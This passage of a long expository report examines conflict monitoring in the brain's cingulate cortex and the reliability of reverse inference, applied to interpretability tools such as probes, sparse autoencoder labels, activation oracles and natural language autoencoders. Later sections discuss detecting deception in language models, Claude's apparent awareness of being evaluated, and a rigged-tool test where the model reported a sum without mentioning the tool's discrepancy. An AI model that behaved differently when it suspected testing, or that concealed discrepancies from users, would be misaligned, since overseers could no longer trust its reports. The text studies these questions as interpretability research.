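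The models also led to new predictions. If errors activate the cingulate because they involve conflict, then correct but difficult responses should activate the same spot. A team led by Cameron Carter, one of the paper's authors, tested this in 1998 with a task in which participants pressed one key when an X followed an A and another key for every other pair. Because 70% of the pairs were A then X, people came to expect an X after any A. The same area of the cingulate became more active when a pair broke such expectations and when participants made errors. In another study, people named a verb that goes with a noun. The cingulate was more active when they chose a weakly related verb, such as "hear" for "bell", than when they chose a strongly related one, such as "ring".

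### Closing the loop

These simulations show how a unit could register conflict. To replace the homunculus, the signal must also change what happens next. Botvinick and colleagues therefore let the energy on one trial set the strength of control on the following one:

C(t+1) = λC(t) + (1 − λ)(αE(t) + β)

C is the strength of control and t is the trial number. λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old value carries over, while α and β convert energy into units of control. The values for the flanker task were λ = 0.5, α = 4.41 and β = 1.08. If control is at 2 and a trial produces an energy of 0.5, the new value is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (4.41 × 0.5 + 1.08), or about 2.64. An energy of 0.1 would instead lower control to about 1.76. Control in this model is input to the units that attend to each position, with a fixed total of 3. After the high-conflict trial, the middle position gets 2.64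 and each side position gets 0.18. After the low-conflict trial, each side position gets 0.62, so the outer letters affect the next response more.

The loop predicts that after a trial with mismatched letters, people will be faster and more accurate if the next trial is also mismatched, and slower if it is matched, because they lose the help of the outer letters. Experimenters had already found this pattern. In the Stroop task, the loop predicts less interference when incongruent trials are frequent. An earlier experiment had found this when it raised their share from 12.5% to 37.5%. In a simple choice between two buttons, where control makes the model more cautious, the loop predicts slower and more accurate responses for a few trials after an error.

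A person might also slow down after an error because she realises she made one. Unlike that explanation, the loop predicts that she will also slow down after a correct response that involved enough conflict.

The good fit to behaviour is weaker evidence than the first set of simulations. The loop has three adjustable numbers, and the modellers chose different values for each task. They also changed the noise in one older model and some weights in another to improve the fit, though they reported that the overall pattern did not depend on these changes. They claimed only that the mechanism is sufficient to produce the behaviour.

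The loop replaces part of the homunculus with simpler parts. One multiplies and adds, another changes an input, and neither has the general ability that the theory set out to explain. Dennett recommended this kind of replacement, and it partly answers the charge of disguised dualism. But conflict sets only the amount of control, so the model explains when to try harder but not how a person knows whether to attend more to the middle letter, favour colour over word, or become more cautious. In each simulation the researchers made that choice, assuming that a participant would get it from the instructions.

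### Conflict or control?

Several earlier theories held that the cingulate imposes control, for example by selecting which process will govern the response. If so, it should be most active when control is strong. If it instead responds to conflict, it should be most active when control is weak and the wrong response gets through.

Carter and colleagues (2000) separated these possibilities with a Stroop task in a scanner. As Botvinick and colleagues describe it, incongruent trials were frequent in half the blocks and relatively rare in the other half. Participants answered incongruent trials faster when they were frequent, which suggests stronger control, but peak cingulate activity on those trials was higher when they were rare. A 1999 flanker experiment similarly found more cingulate activity on mismatched trials that followed a matched one. The cingulate could still be producing a last-second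 burst of control on hard trials, but Botvinick and colleagues argued that no independent evidence showed control changing that quickly.

In 2001 they described the evidence that cingulate activity affects later control as indirect. Kerns and colleagues (2004), in *Anterior cingulate conflict monitoring and adjustments in control*, looked for a link in a Stroop experiment. They controlled for repetition, because people respond faster to a stimulus they have just seen, which can look like an adjustment to conflict. Conflict-related activity in the cingulate predicted both greater activity in the prefrontal cortex, a region many researchers associate with control, and adjustments in behaviour.

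That result supports the loop, but predicting one scan measure from another does not show that the cingulate caused the adjustment. Botvinick and colleagues had proposed better tests. Damage to the cingulate should reduce the adjustments, and stimulating the cells that respond to conflict should make an animal more focused or cautious even when no responses compete. The evidence from damage is mixed. One patient with a rare injury limited to this region had a weaker error signal and corrected fewer errors, as the theory implies. But the patient's electrical response to conflict on correct trials was stronger than normal, which suggests that other frontal regions can respond to conflict without the cingulate.

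### Conflict or time?

Incongruent trials also take longer, so a region that was active for as long as a person worked on each trial would show more activity on them even without conflict. *A thin line between conflict and reaction time effects* describes the usual comparison with congruent trials as confounded, because activity in the medial frontal cortex, the wider area around the cingulate, rises strongly with reaction time.

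Grinband, Savitsky and colleagues (2010), in *The Dorsal Medial Frontal Cortex is Sensitive to Time on Task*, compared scans from a Stroop task with a simulation of conflict in that task. They concluded that the region is sensitive to time on task, not to response conflict or the likelihood of error.

Nick Yeung, Cohen and Botvinick replied in *Errors of interpretation and modeling* that this argument wrongly assumes that conflict must be greater on all incongruent trials than on congruent ones. In the theory, conflict depends on the response units' activity, and the type of trial affects it only indirectly. A participant whose attention wanders on a congruent trial may have both responses active and answer slowly. If she concentrates well on an incongruent trial, she may have little conflict and answer fast. Conflict and reaction time should therefore rise together, so comparing trials with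 equal reaction times also roughly equalises their conflict.

That is a good reply to the argument from the Stroop task, though it also means that ordinary Stroop data can hardly separate the two accounts. Yeung and colleagues added that "time on task" is theoretically weak because it connects behaviour directly to brain activity with no psychological process in between. This complaint is less persuasive, because the need for a psychological process is part of what the two sides dispute. If duration alone predicted the activity, the time-on-task account would be better for not needing such a process.

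A better test is a task that takes time but has no competing response. In *The Congruency Effect in the Posterior Medial Frontal Cortex*, Weissman and Carp (2013) scanned 24 adults during a Stroop-like task and a simple reaction task with only one possible response. In the simple task, the energy among responses should be zero however long the person takes. They concluded that the extra activity on incongruent trials fits time on task better than conflict. A defender of the conflict theory could say that pressing the button competes with waiting. Botvinick and colleagues did count tasks in which people must sometimes withhold a press as cases of conflict. But if waiting always counts as a competitor, almost any task involves conflict and the theory becomes hard to test.

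Other findings favour the conflict account. Beldzik, Domagalik and colleagues (2015), in *Brain Activations Related to Saccadic Response Conflict*, had participants respond by moving their eyes and reported that conflict-related activity was not sensitive to time on task. Errors are also hard for the time account to explain, because they activate the region strongly even though they tend to be fast. Botvinick and colleagues had pointed out the speed of errors when answering an earlier proposal that the cingulate responds to difficulty. Time on task could still explain the difference between congruent and incongruent trials if errors activate the region for some other reason.

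The two sides may not always be discussing the same part of the brain. Some write about the cingulate and others about the dorsal or posterior medial frontal cortex. Clairis and Lopez-Persem note that even the borders of the region are controversial, in *Debates on the dorsomedial prefrontal/dorsal anterior cingulate cortex*.

### A region with too many explanations

Ebitz and Hayden (2016), in *Dorsal anterior cingulate*, compare the region to a Rorschach test, in which people's descriptions of inkblots may reveal more about the people than about the ink. Besides conflict and time, the region's activity is associated with reward, errors, surprise, uncertainty, learning and arousal, among other things. A scan that shows the cingulate active therefore doesn't by itself show that the person was in conflict. Neuroscientists call this the problem of reverse inference.

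Botvinick and Cohen later revised the account in their 2001 paper. With Shenhav, they proposed in *The Expected Value of Control* (2013) that the region allocates control according to how worthwhile it would be. If a participant faces a hard Stroop trial and will earn nothing for getting it right, the original loop would still raise control because conflict is high, but on the revised theory the effort may not be worth it. Conflict still matters as a sign that control could help. A later simulation study, *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination*, builds on both the conflict model and the mathematics of expected value.

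Kolling, Wittmann and colleagues (2016), in *Anterior cingulate cortex and the value of the environment*, start instead from decisions about whether to stay with a course of action or switch, such as whether an animal should keep feeding from one bush or search for another. In their view, the region carries information about value that helps regulate persistence and change. They can explain activity on a Stroop trial by the need to override the default response, without treating conflict as the region's main function.

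Ebitz and Hayden say that the two camps largely agree about the signals and dispute what they mean, but they warn against treating the dispute as a choice of terms. One camp holds that the region regulates the processes that turn perception into action, and the other that it is part of those processes. An experiment could favour either view, which would not be possible if they were two labels for the same claim. Ebitz and Hayden don't conclude from the inkblot comparison that mental words are a story told about neural activity, though it may seem to support that view.

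Scans average over many neurons, so conflict might have appeared in the scans even if no single neuron responded to it. Recordings from single neurons have not consistently shown conflict signals. Ebitz and Hayden suggest that heavy training may partly explain this, since monkeys that have long practised a task adjust little after a difficult trial.

Fu and colleagues (2022), in *The geometry of domain-general performance monitoring in the human medial frontal cortex*, recorded single neurons in people performing two tasks with three types of conflict. Some neurons encoded conflict, some errors, and others the probability of conflict, all intermixed in the same area. The group's activity had both a pattern that generalised across tasks and features specific to each task. Neurons that encoded conflict after it occurred updated the estimate of how likely it was to occur again.

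This is closer to what the word "monitoring" suggests than anything a scan could show. A signal of elapsed time alone probably would not update an estimate of future conflict. *Cascade of neural processing orchestrates cognitive control in human frontal cortex* provides similar evidence from larger electrodes, 469 in frontal cortex, including 34 in the cingulate. At one cingulate electrode, the signal in the Stroop task was stronger on incongruent trials, regardless of the word and colour. Neither kind of recording shows what would happen if someone interfered with these neurons.

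The error signal can also be interpreted another way. *Error‐Related Brain Activity Indicates Immediate Auto‐Cancellation of Action Slips* simulates the conflict model with the same energy formula, but its title attributes the brain activity to the automatic cancelling of a mistaken movement.

### What the word adds to the formula

A critic of mental words might suggest keeping the formula and dropping the word "conflict". If everyone wrote "response-layer energy" instead, the simulations would run the same way, and someone who already had the model could predict the next reaction time equally well.

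But anyone can apply the formula to any set of connected units, including sets that have nothing to do with choosing an answer. Botvinick and colleagues chose certain units because they stand for saying "red" and saying "green", and a person can't say both at once. The negative weight puts this incompatibility into the model without explaining it. Once we know what the units stand for, we can also see why attending harder to colour is a sensible response to high energy, and what the Stroop task has in common with completing FI.

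Much of that explanation comes from treating the units as representations, and less from the word "conflict". A cautious scientist could instead write "joint activation of units for incompatible actions" and lose very little. She would still be describing more than a list of firing rates, but her description wouldn't require the cingulate to feel torn. Bennett and Hacker allow extended uses of words that lead to testable theories, so they would have some reason to accept "conflict" here, though they might still object to "detects".

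The word "conflict" also has a broader meaning than the formula. If experiments showed that neurons compute something other than Hopfield energy, scientists could replace the equation and still speak of conflict. This flexibility also makes it easier to apply the word to a result after the fact. Some studies found more cingulate activity on congruent Stroop trials than on neutral ones, although on congruent trials the word and the ink color require the same response. Botvinick and colleagues suggested that the conflict might be between the tasks of reading the word and naming the color. They may be right, and they proposed a way to test the idea. But conflict explains a result only when someone has specified beforehand which representations compete and how to measure the competition.

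If the time-on-task account were right, "the cingulate detected conflict" would be false, because the extra activity would reflect only how long the person had been working. Two responses might still compete elsewhere in the brain, and their competition might still explain why the person was slow. Another region might even detect the conflict and trigger more control. If the theory of expected value were right, conflict would be one of several things that affect the cingulate, and an explanation of why someone took more care would also have to mention what they stood to gain by it. Kolling and colleagues would refer to the value of switching instead. These last two accounts replace "conflict" with other everyday words about choice, such as "value" and "effort", so they would not help someone who wanted to avoid mental words altogether.

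## Reading mental words off activity, in brain scans and in networks

Botvinick and colleagues started from a definition of conflict and worked out what activity it should produce. Researchers often reason in the opposite direction, which is called reverse inference. They see activity in the cingulate and conclude that the participants were in conflict, or they see a feature become active in a language model and conclude that the model is thinking about deception. How reliable these conclusions are depends on facts that the recording does not contain.

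### From an active region to a mental process

The psychologist Russell Poldrack analysed reverse inference in 2006 with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once we have seen its supposed effect. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* sets out the formula:

P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) / P(activity)

The left side is the probability the researcher wants, that the mental process took place given that the region was active. An ordinary scanning experiment instead estimates P(activity | process), by giving people a task that engages the process and seeing whether the region responds. P(process), the prior, is the probability that the process took place, as judged before looking at the scan. P(activity) is the probability that the region is active for any reason, including reasons unrelated to the process.

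Suppose a region is active in 80% of studies that engage a process and in 40% of those that do not. The table shows the expected results for 100 studies under two different priors.

| Prior | Active, process engaged | Active, process not engaged | Probability of the process, given activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 40/60, or 67% |
| 20% | 16 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 16/48, or 33% |

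In both rows, the activity doubles the odds that the process occurred, because the region is twice as likely to be active when the process occurs as when it doesn't. The odds rise from 1:1 to 2:1 in the first row, which makes the process probable, but only from 1:4 to 1:2 in the second, which leaves it improbable. Activity in a more selective region would be much stronger evidence. If the region were active in only 5% of the other studies, a prior of 20% would rise to 80%.

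The prior probability of conflict depends on the task. People answer slowly and make mistakes on incongruent Stroop trials, so we already have good reason to expect conflict there, and activity in the cingulate adds little evidence. In a task where nobody knows whether conflict occurs, the scan would be more useful, but the conclusion would be much less secure.

Many papers have nevertheless inferred conflict from activity in the cingulate. *When fixing problems kills personal development* explains that physical or mental effort recruits the same area even without conflict. That paper also relies on a reverse inference, and it calls the view that all such inferences are invalid "overly pessimistic". The formula supports this judgment, because if a region is more active when a process occurs than when it doesn't, activity there is some evidence of the process, though how much must be determined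 empirically.

Brain activity sometimes provides very little evidence about which mental process is occurring. Joshua Greene and colleagues hold that some moral judgements come from emotional processes and others from deliberate reasoning, and they have supported this with scans of people judging moral dilemmas. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* cites Klein's criticism that regions involved in many different processes can provide only "an extremely weak test" of such a theory.

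One remedy is to pool many experiments. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* describes databases that researchers can use to estimate how often a region is active across many tasks, including the missing figure for tasks that do not engage a given mental process. They can also use the databases to train a classifier to infer the process from the whole pattern of activity. But someone has to record which process each task engages, so a mistaken theory of the Stroop task would lead to wrong labels in the database.

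The same arithmetic applies to probes. A probe might flag 90% of a model's deceptive replies and only 1% of its honest ones. If one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, then in 100,000 replies the probe will flag 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only about 8% of the flagged replies are deceptive, although the probe would look excellent on a test set with equal numbers of deceptive and honest replies.

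### A dead salmon and a random network

Anyone making a reverse inference assumes that the measured activity is real. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using a standard analysis of the time, they found places in the salmon's brain where the signal appeared to predict the emotional situations.

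*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) traces this error to a failure to correct for multiple comparisons. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tests each one separately. If a test gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing is happening, 10,000 tests of pure noise will give about 500 false alarms. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 0.05 to 0.000005.

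The paper gives a similar demonstration with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers replaced all its weights with random numbers, erasing everything it had learned. They gave it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, averaged the activations over each sentence, and tested whether these averages correlated with the review being positive or negative. Some components of the activity passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment with better than trivial accuracy. The researchers had deliberately not corrected for multiple comparisons, and they expected the weak correlations to disappear after correction.

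A correction does not help when a result is far above chance but no better than a random network would give. A probe can score above chance on a random network because the network still receives the review. The words "awful" and "wonderful" enter as different lists of numbers, and random layers scramble these lists without making them the same. The comparison with the salmon is therefore imperfect, because the salmon's brain carried no information about the photographs, while the random network does carry information about the review, which the probe correctly detects. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that the network had worked out what the reviewer thought.

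The proposed safeguard is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network and count how many do at least as well as the trained one. The p-value is that count plus one, divided by the number of copies plus one. If 7 of 100 random copies matched or beat the trained network, p would be 8/101, or about 0.08.

The researchers tried this with 1,000 review sentences and 100 random copies of BERT. Probes on every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing, but their results did not differ significantly from those on the random copies. The later layers came closer to a significant difference. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random copies. In a third test, probes on a small language model called Pythia-160m predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random copies in this test kept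 the trained model's initial word vectors, which accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing the vectors through random layers reduced the figure to about 38%, and by the final layers the trained network did clearly better than the random copies.

The sentiment result shows only that the accuracy of these probes is no evidence that training gave BERT an ability to recognise sentiment. BERT may still have information about sentiment and use it. What the test measures also depends on the kind of random copy. Comparing BERT with copies that keep its trained word vectors shows what training adds in the later layers, while comparing it with fully random copies shows what training adds overall. Even if probes were more accurate on BERT than on the random copies, that wouldn't establish a particular explanation, since several may fit the same network.

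### Writing and scoring labels for features

A probe tests for a property that the researcher has chosen in advance. To find features without choosing them first, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a long list of units, only a few of which may be active at once. Each unit is a candidate feature. There may be tens of thousands of units, so researchers usually have a language model label them. They show the model passages that strongly activate a unit and ask it to describe what the passages have in common.

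*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to score a label. In simulation, a language model is given the label and predicts how active the unit will be on each word, and the score depends on how well its predictions correlate with the real activity. In detection, the model picks out the passages that activate the unit. In fuzzing, it is given passages with certain words marked and judges whether the marked words activate the unit. Heap and colleagues mainly used fuzzing because simulation takes a lot of computation.

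All three methods test whether the label predicts when the unit is active. Suppose a unit responds only to the word "afraid" and a model labels it "fear". If every frightening passage in the test contains that word, the label will score almost perfectly. It would score worse if the test included "her hands shook as the footsteps came closer", which does not activate the unit, and "I'm afraid we're closed", which does.

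Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They sampled 100 units from each autoencoder and had a language model label them. In the larger models, the labels for random networks scored about as well as those for trained ones. Scores fell to around chance only in a control where each word was replaced with new random noise every time it appeared. It seems a unit can get a high-scoring label as long as the same word always has the same effect on the network.

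The labels may therefore be correct in random networks too. Units in random networks tended to respond to only one word or a few at every layer, while units in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words. Heap and colleagues recommend measuring how abstract a feature is, in addition to scoring its label. Random networks do not always do as well as trained ones. The gap was larger in the smallest Pythia models, and trained networks also did better in earlier studies of one-layer language models and of models trained on chess.

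### A chip that engineers understand

Researchers can also test a method on a system they already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and simulated all 3,510 of its transistors accurately enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games as three kinds of behaviour. They removed transistors one at a time, much as a neuroscientist might study damage to small parts of a brain, and some transistors seemed specific to one game.

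Each of these transistors switches a current, and it may belong to a circuit for an operation, such as a kind of addition, that only one of the three games happens to use. An engineer wouldn't call it a transistor for that game. Someone who labeled it "needed for this game" would describe all three tests correctly, but would wrongly predict that a fourth game using the same operation could run without it.

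This mistake differs from the salmon one because the effect was real and the experimenters intervened rather than looking for correlations. They showed that the game depends on the transistor, but not what the transistor does. Similarly, removing a component might stop a language model from lying in every test a researcher has tried. The component might have something to do with honesty, or it might keep track of what each character knows, which all those tests happened to require.

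### Descriptions written by another model

Newer systems describe a whole activation pattern in sentences. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, called oracles, to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Their software adds the recorded activations to the oracle's own at placeholders in a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". The training set of about a million examples included questions about the instructions the other model had received, yes-or-no questions about texts, and requests for the words just before or after those whose activations were recorded.

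*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may get such answers right by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations and answering from that text. For example, an oracle asked whether a model thinks a user is sad might recover the words "my dog died" and say yes, as anyone could who read those words without seeing the activations.

Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested oracles on information that was not in the text. In one test, developers had trained models to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined the model's internals. In another, models had learned facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite food, and the oracle received activations only from the words "My name is" and a name. On models with public weights, the oracle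 was right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for a version not trained as an oracle. Those models could answer over 80% of the questions when asked directly. On Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracle was right 35% of the time. The oracles thus recovered some knowledge that the text did not supply, but most of their answers in these two tests were wrong, and they often answered even when their confidence was low.

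Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, dispensed with the questions. In this system from Anthropic, a model called the verbaliser writes a description of an activation pattern, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. Training rewards both for making the rebuilt pattern close to the original. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

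FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of the patterns from their mean)

A score of 0 means doing no better than guessing the average pattern every time, and 1 is perfect. The systems scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after initial training on summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can identify a pattern without being true of it. In the example from the start of this report, with patterns for "key", "keys", "cat" and "cats", a verbaliser could always write "plural" for the singular patterns and "singular" for the plural ones. If the reconstructor had learned this swap, it could rebuild all four patterns perfectly from descriptions that were all wrong about number. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a real case that fits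 the objection. Chalnev independently built a similar system whose descriptions picked out the right pattern from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple probes were better at classifying the same patterns.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French, and reconstruction barely got worse. The information therefore probably doesn't lie in odd wording, but a code that consistently swapped "singular" and "plural" could survive translation.

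Editing a description is a better test. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man grabbing a carrot, and the verbaliser's description of the activity at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two activity patterns it produced. The model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings, though only about half the attempts succeeded. The edit should not have worked this way if the words had meant something else to the reconstructor.

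The edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The model's instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd number, but the model usually gave an even one. The researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward. Steering the model with the difference between the original and edited versions made odd answers more common. The edit added no odd numbers to the descriptions, so it seems to have changed something that affected the choice of number. But the researchers report that the model's original behaviour was fragile, and that the experiment did not seem to replicate through the public version of the model.

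The most striking claims concern what a model suspects but does not say. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions indicated Claude was aware of being tested on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations. The researchers counted a transcript as aware if any one of 50 sampled descriptions mentioned a test. This raises the problem of multiple comparisons again. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per description would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts, so the comparison with ordinary conversations is essential. The measure also fell or stayed level when the researchers made the test questions more realistic, and it moved in the expected direction when they steered the model towards or away from awareness of testing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the measure is useful for comparing conditions,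 but that a score of 26% does not mean the model believes it is being tested 26% of the time.

The descriptions also contain many false statements. Researchers can check claims about the text the model has read, and those about general themes are more reliable than those about names or quotations. Claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring words are also more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too inconsistent to show whether an individual claim was true. Researchers can't check claims about the model's reasoning against the text, so it is uncertain whether these patterns hold for them.

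Some of the mental words in these descriptions may also come from the verbaliser's training rather than from the activations. Before its main training, the verbaliser learned from summaries by another Claude model, which was instructed to focus on what a language model reading the text must be "thinking about". If the verbaliser writes that a model "suspects" a test, it could be correct about the test but use the word "suspects" only because of this earlier training.

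Later work tries to separate the ways a description can go wrong. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) evaluates each claim separately for whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measure how much information a description contains, whether the context supports its claims, and how well it is written. They found that a different training signal, based on the whole range of patterns that would fit a description, slowed the growth of unsupported claims without losing the gains in information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims during training, so whether training makes the problem worse may depend on the model or the measure.

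The system in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) first reconstructs the source text from the activation, and then a separate model answers questions about the reconstruction. This method openly uses the shortcut that worried the builders of oracles, with the advantage that a person can read the reconstructed text. But that text shows the network's input, which may be quite different from what the network has inferred from it.

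### Representing conflict and being in conflict

Even when a label is correct, it can be unclear whose state it describes. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 Anthropic study of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, labelled one feature "inner conflict". A feature like this might respond to a story about a woman torn between her family and her country. The model would then represent her conflict, and could do so without being in conflict itself, just as a reader can follow the story without feeling torn.

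By Botvinick and colleagues' definition, the older Stroop model could be in conflict before they added a unit to represent conflict, because its units for the incompatible answers "red" and "green" could be active together. So a system can be in conflict or represent conflict without doing both.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to use a software tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the difference. A separate method for tracing influences inside the network found a feature for numbers ending in 91 and another for numbers ending in 92, with the first prevailing. This competition between incompatible answers is close to Botvinick and colleagues' definition of conflict, although nobody calculated an energy. Descriptions of the model's activity also mentioned deception and incorrectness, but only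 at the point where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. That is sensible, since a plan should appear earlier, but the descriptions can miss things. In another test, the model wrote that it suspected an evaluation, but descriptions of the activity at neighbouring words did not mention this.

The same distinction affects the figures on awareness of testing. Two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal coding work counted as showing awareness, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The model had good reason to represent testing in those conversations, whether or not it believed it was being tested.

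A researcher could check an "inner conflict" feature by separately varying whether the model's instructions conflict and whether the text is about conflict. She could give the model contradictory instructions that never mention conflict, and then give it consistent instructions along with a story about someone who is torn. If the feature responded only to the story, it would represent conflict as a topic. If it responded to the contradictory instructions, she would still need to vary their wording and subject to rule out a response to contradictory text. She would then need to steer the feature to see whether the model became more careful, for instance by asking the user which instruction to follow.

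## When a pattern of activity counts as representing something

A feature or neuron may become active whenever conflict is present and still not represent conflict, because such correlations are very common. *What are we talking about?*, an article by neuroscientists and philosophers in The Transmitter, notes that recordings from all over the brain, even early sensory areas, correlate with an animal's movements and choices. It also mentions the central pattern generator, a neural circuit that can produce the rhythm of walking. Some of its cells may fire in step with a leg's position and speed, so a scientist could decode the leg's movements from them, but the circuit can drive the leg without containing anything that represents it.

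A cell may also respond to several things even though scientists want to say it represents only one. *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation* (Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa) gives the example of the flashes people see when they press on their eyes. Neurons in the retina respond to pressure as well as to light, but scientists say they represent light, because only the response to light has to do with seeing.

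### What a representation does

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the philosopher William Ramsey argued that anyone who calls an inner state a representation should give its "job description", an explanation of what the state does in the system that makes it a representation and not just a cause. He compared many supposed representations to the firing pin of a gun. The pin's movement correlates almost perfectly with the pulling of the trigger and fires the gun, but we learn nothing more about guns by saying that the pin represents the trigger.

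On Nicholas Shea's influential account in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), a state represents something if it has a relation to the world that the system uses to perform its function. The relation may be a correlation or a match in structure, as when distances on a map correspond to distances on the ground. A function is roughly an outcome that the system reliably reaches in varied circumstances and that evolution or learning has preserved because of its effects.

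Place cells, neurons in a rat's hippocampus, become active when the rat is in particular locations. The rat can use this correlation to find its way back to food from many starting points, and it keeps doing so because it gets fed. We can then explain its success by saying that the cells represented its location correctly, and some of its failures by saying that they represented it wrongly. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which researchers stimulated place cells for a location the rat was not in, and the rat behaved in a way that suited that location.

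A gun's firing pin has only one cause and one effect, whereas the movement that follows from a place cell's activity depends on where the food is. The difference is one of degree, and Shea's account places some simple detectors near the boundary between representing something and not.

### Four kinds of evidence

Pohl and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience* in 2026, don't try to define representation. They sort the evidence that neuroscientists give for it under four headings, which they call sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality. The first three have formulas, in which s is the feature of interest, r is the neural response and n is any other feature:

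Sensitivity = I(s;r) / H(s)

Specificity = I(s;r) / H(r)

Invariance = 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s)

H is entropy, here the amount of uncertainty about something, measured in bits. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The vertical bar means we already know what comes after it.

Pohl and colleagues imagine a participant who looks at apples and decides whether to eat them. Suppose half the apples are ripe and a neural response has four equally common levels. Levels 1 and 2 occur only with unripe apples, and levels 3 and 4 only with ripe ones. Ripeness then has 1 bit of entropy, the response has 2 bits, and they share 1 bit. Sensitivity is 1, because anyone who knows the response can tell whether the apple is ripe. Specificity is only 0.5, because half of the variation in the response is unrelated to ripeness. If that half is noise, the response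 is fully invariant to the colour of the packaging. But if unripe apples produce level 1 in a blue box and level 2 in a red one, and ripe apples produce level 3 in a blue box and level 4 in a red one, invariance to packaging colour is 0.

Researchers usually test sensitivity to a feature by decoding it from recordings. This gives only a lower bound on the information about the feature in the activity, since a better decoder might extract more. Decoding can also mislead if the experimenters overlook a relevant feature. If all the red apples are ripe and all the green ones unripe, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. Experimenters can avoid this by including apples that are green even when ripe.

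Sensitivity is also a poor guide to where in the brain a representation is. Processing can preserve or lose information about a stimulus but can't create it, so later visual areas can't carry more information about an object's category than the signals that reached them. A powerful enough decoder can read an object's category from early visual areas. Later areas are more specific to the category and more invariant to features such as the object's orientation. Scientists test specificity by predicting the response from the feature, and invariance by changing other features while keeping that one fixed. The strength of a reverse inference also depends on specificity.

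In research on number, one kind of evidence for representation can be strong while another is disputed. Some neurons in the parietal cortex fire at different rates depending on how many items a monkey sees, and monkeys stopped responding to number when researchers inactivated such neurons. But in one study of people, the number that a brain area responded to most depended on the size of the items. The area may therefore represent a mixture of number and size, at least when the task doesn't require people to attend to number alone.

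Functionality means that later brain processes use the information. No measure of information can establish this, because activity may correlate with both a stimulus and a choice without affecting the choice. Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021) list an effect on behaviour as a criterion for representation, separate from correlation. The best evidence comes from interventions. In 1990, Salzman and colleagues stimulated neurons in the middle temporal area (MT) that respond most to motion in a particular direction, and monkeys became more likely to report motion in that direction.

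### Silencing a decision signal

A study by Leor Katz and colleagues (2016) shows that the correlation between neural activity and a choice can be a poor guide to whether the brain uses that activity to make the choice. Monkeys watched a moving pattern and reported its direction by looking at one of two targets, while the researchers recorded from MT and the lateral intraparietal area (LIP). In LIP, firing rates changed over a trial much as they would if the neurons were adding up evidence, and fluctuations in firing correlated strongly with the monkey's choice. The correlation with choice was weak in MT.

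The researchers then silenced each area in turn with a drug. Silencing MT made the monkeys much worse at the task, but silencing LIP had no measurable effect on their decisions. The drug had clearly worked in LIP, because it changed where the monkeys looked in another task with a free choice of targets. Someone who had seen only the recordings would probably have picked LIP as the place where the monkeys decide.

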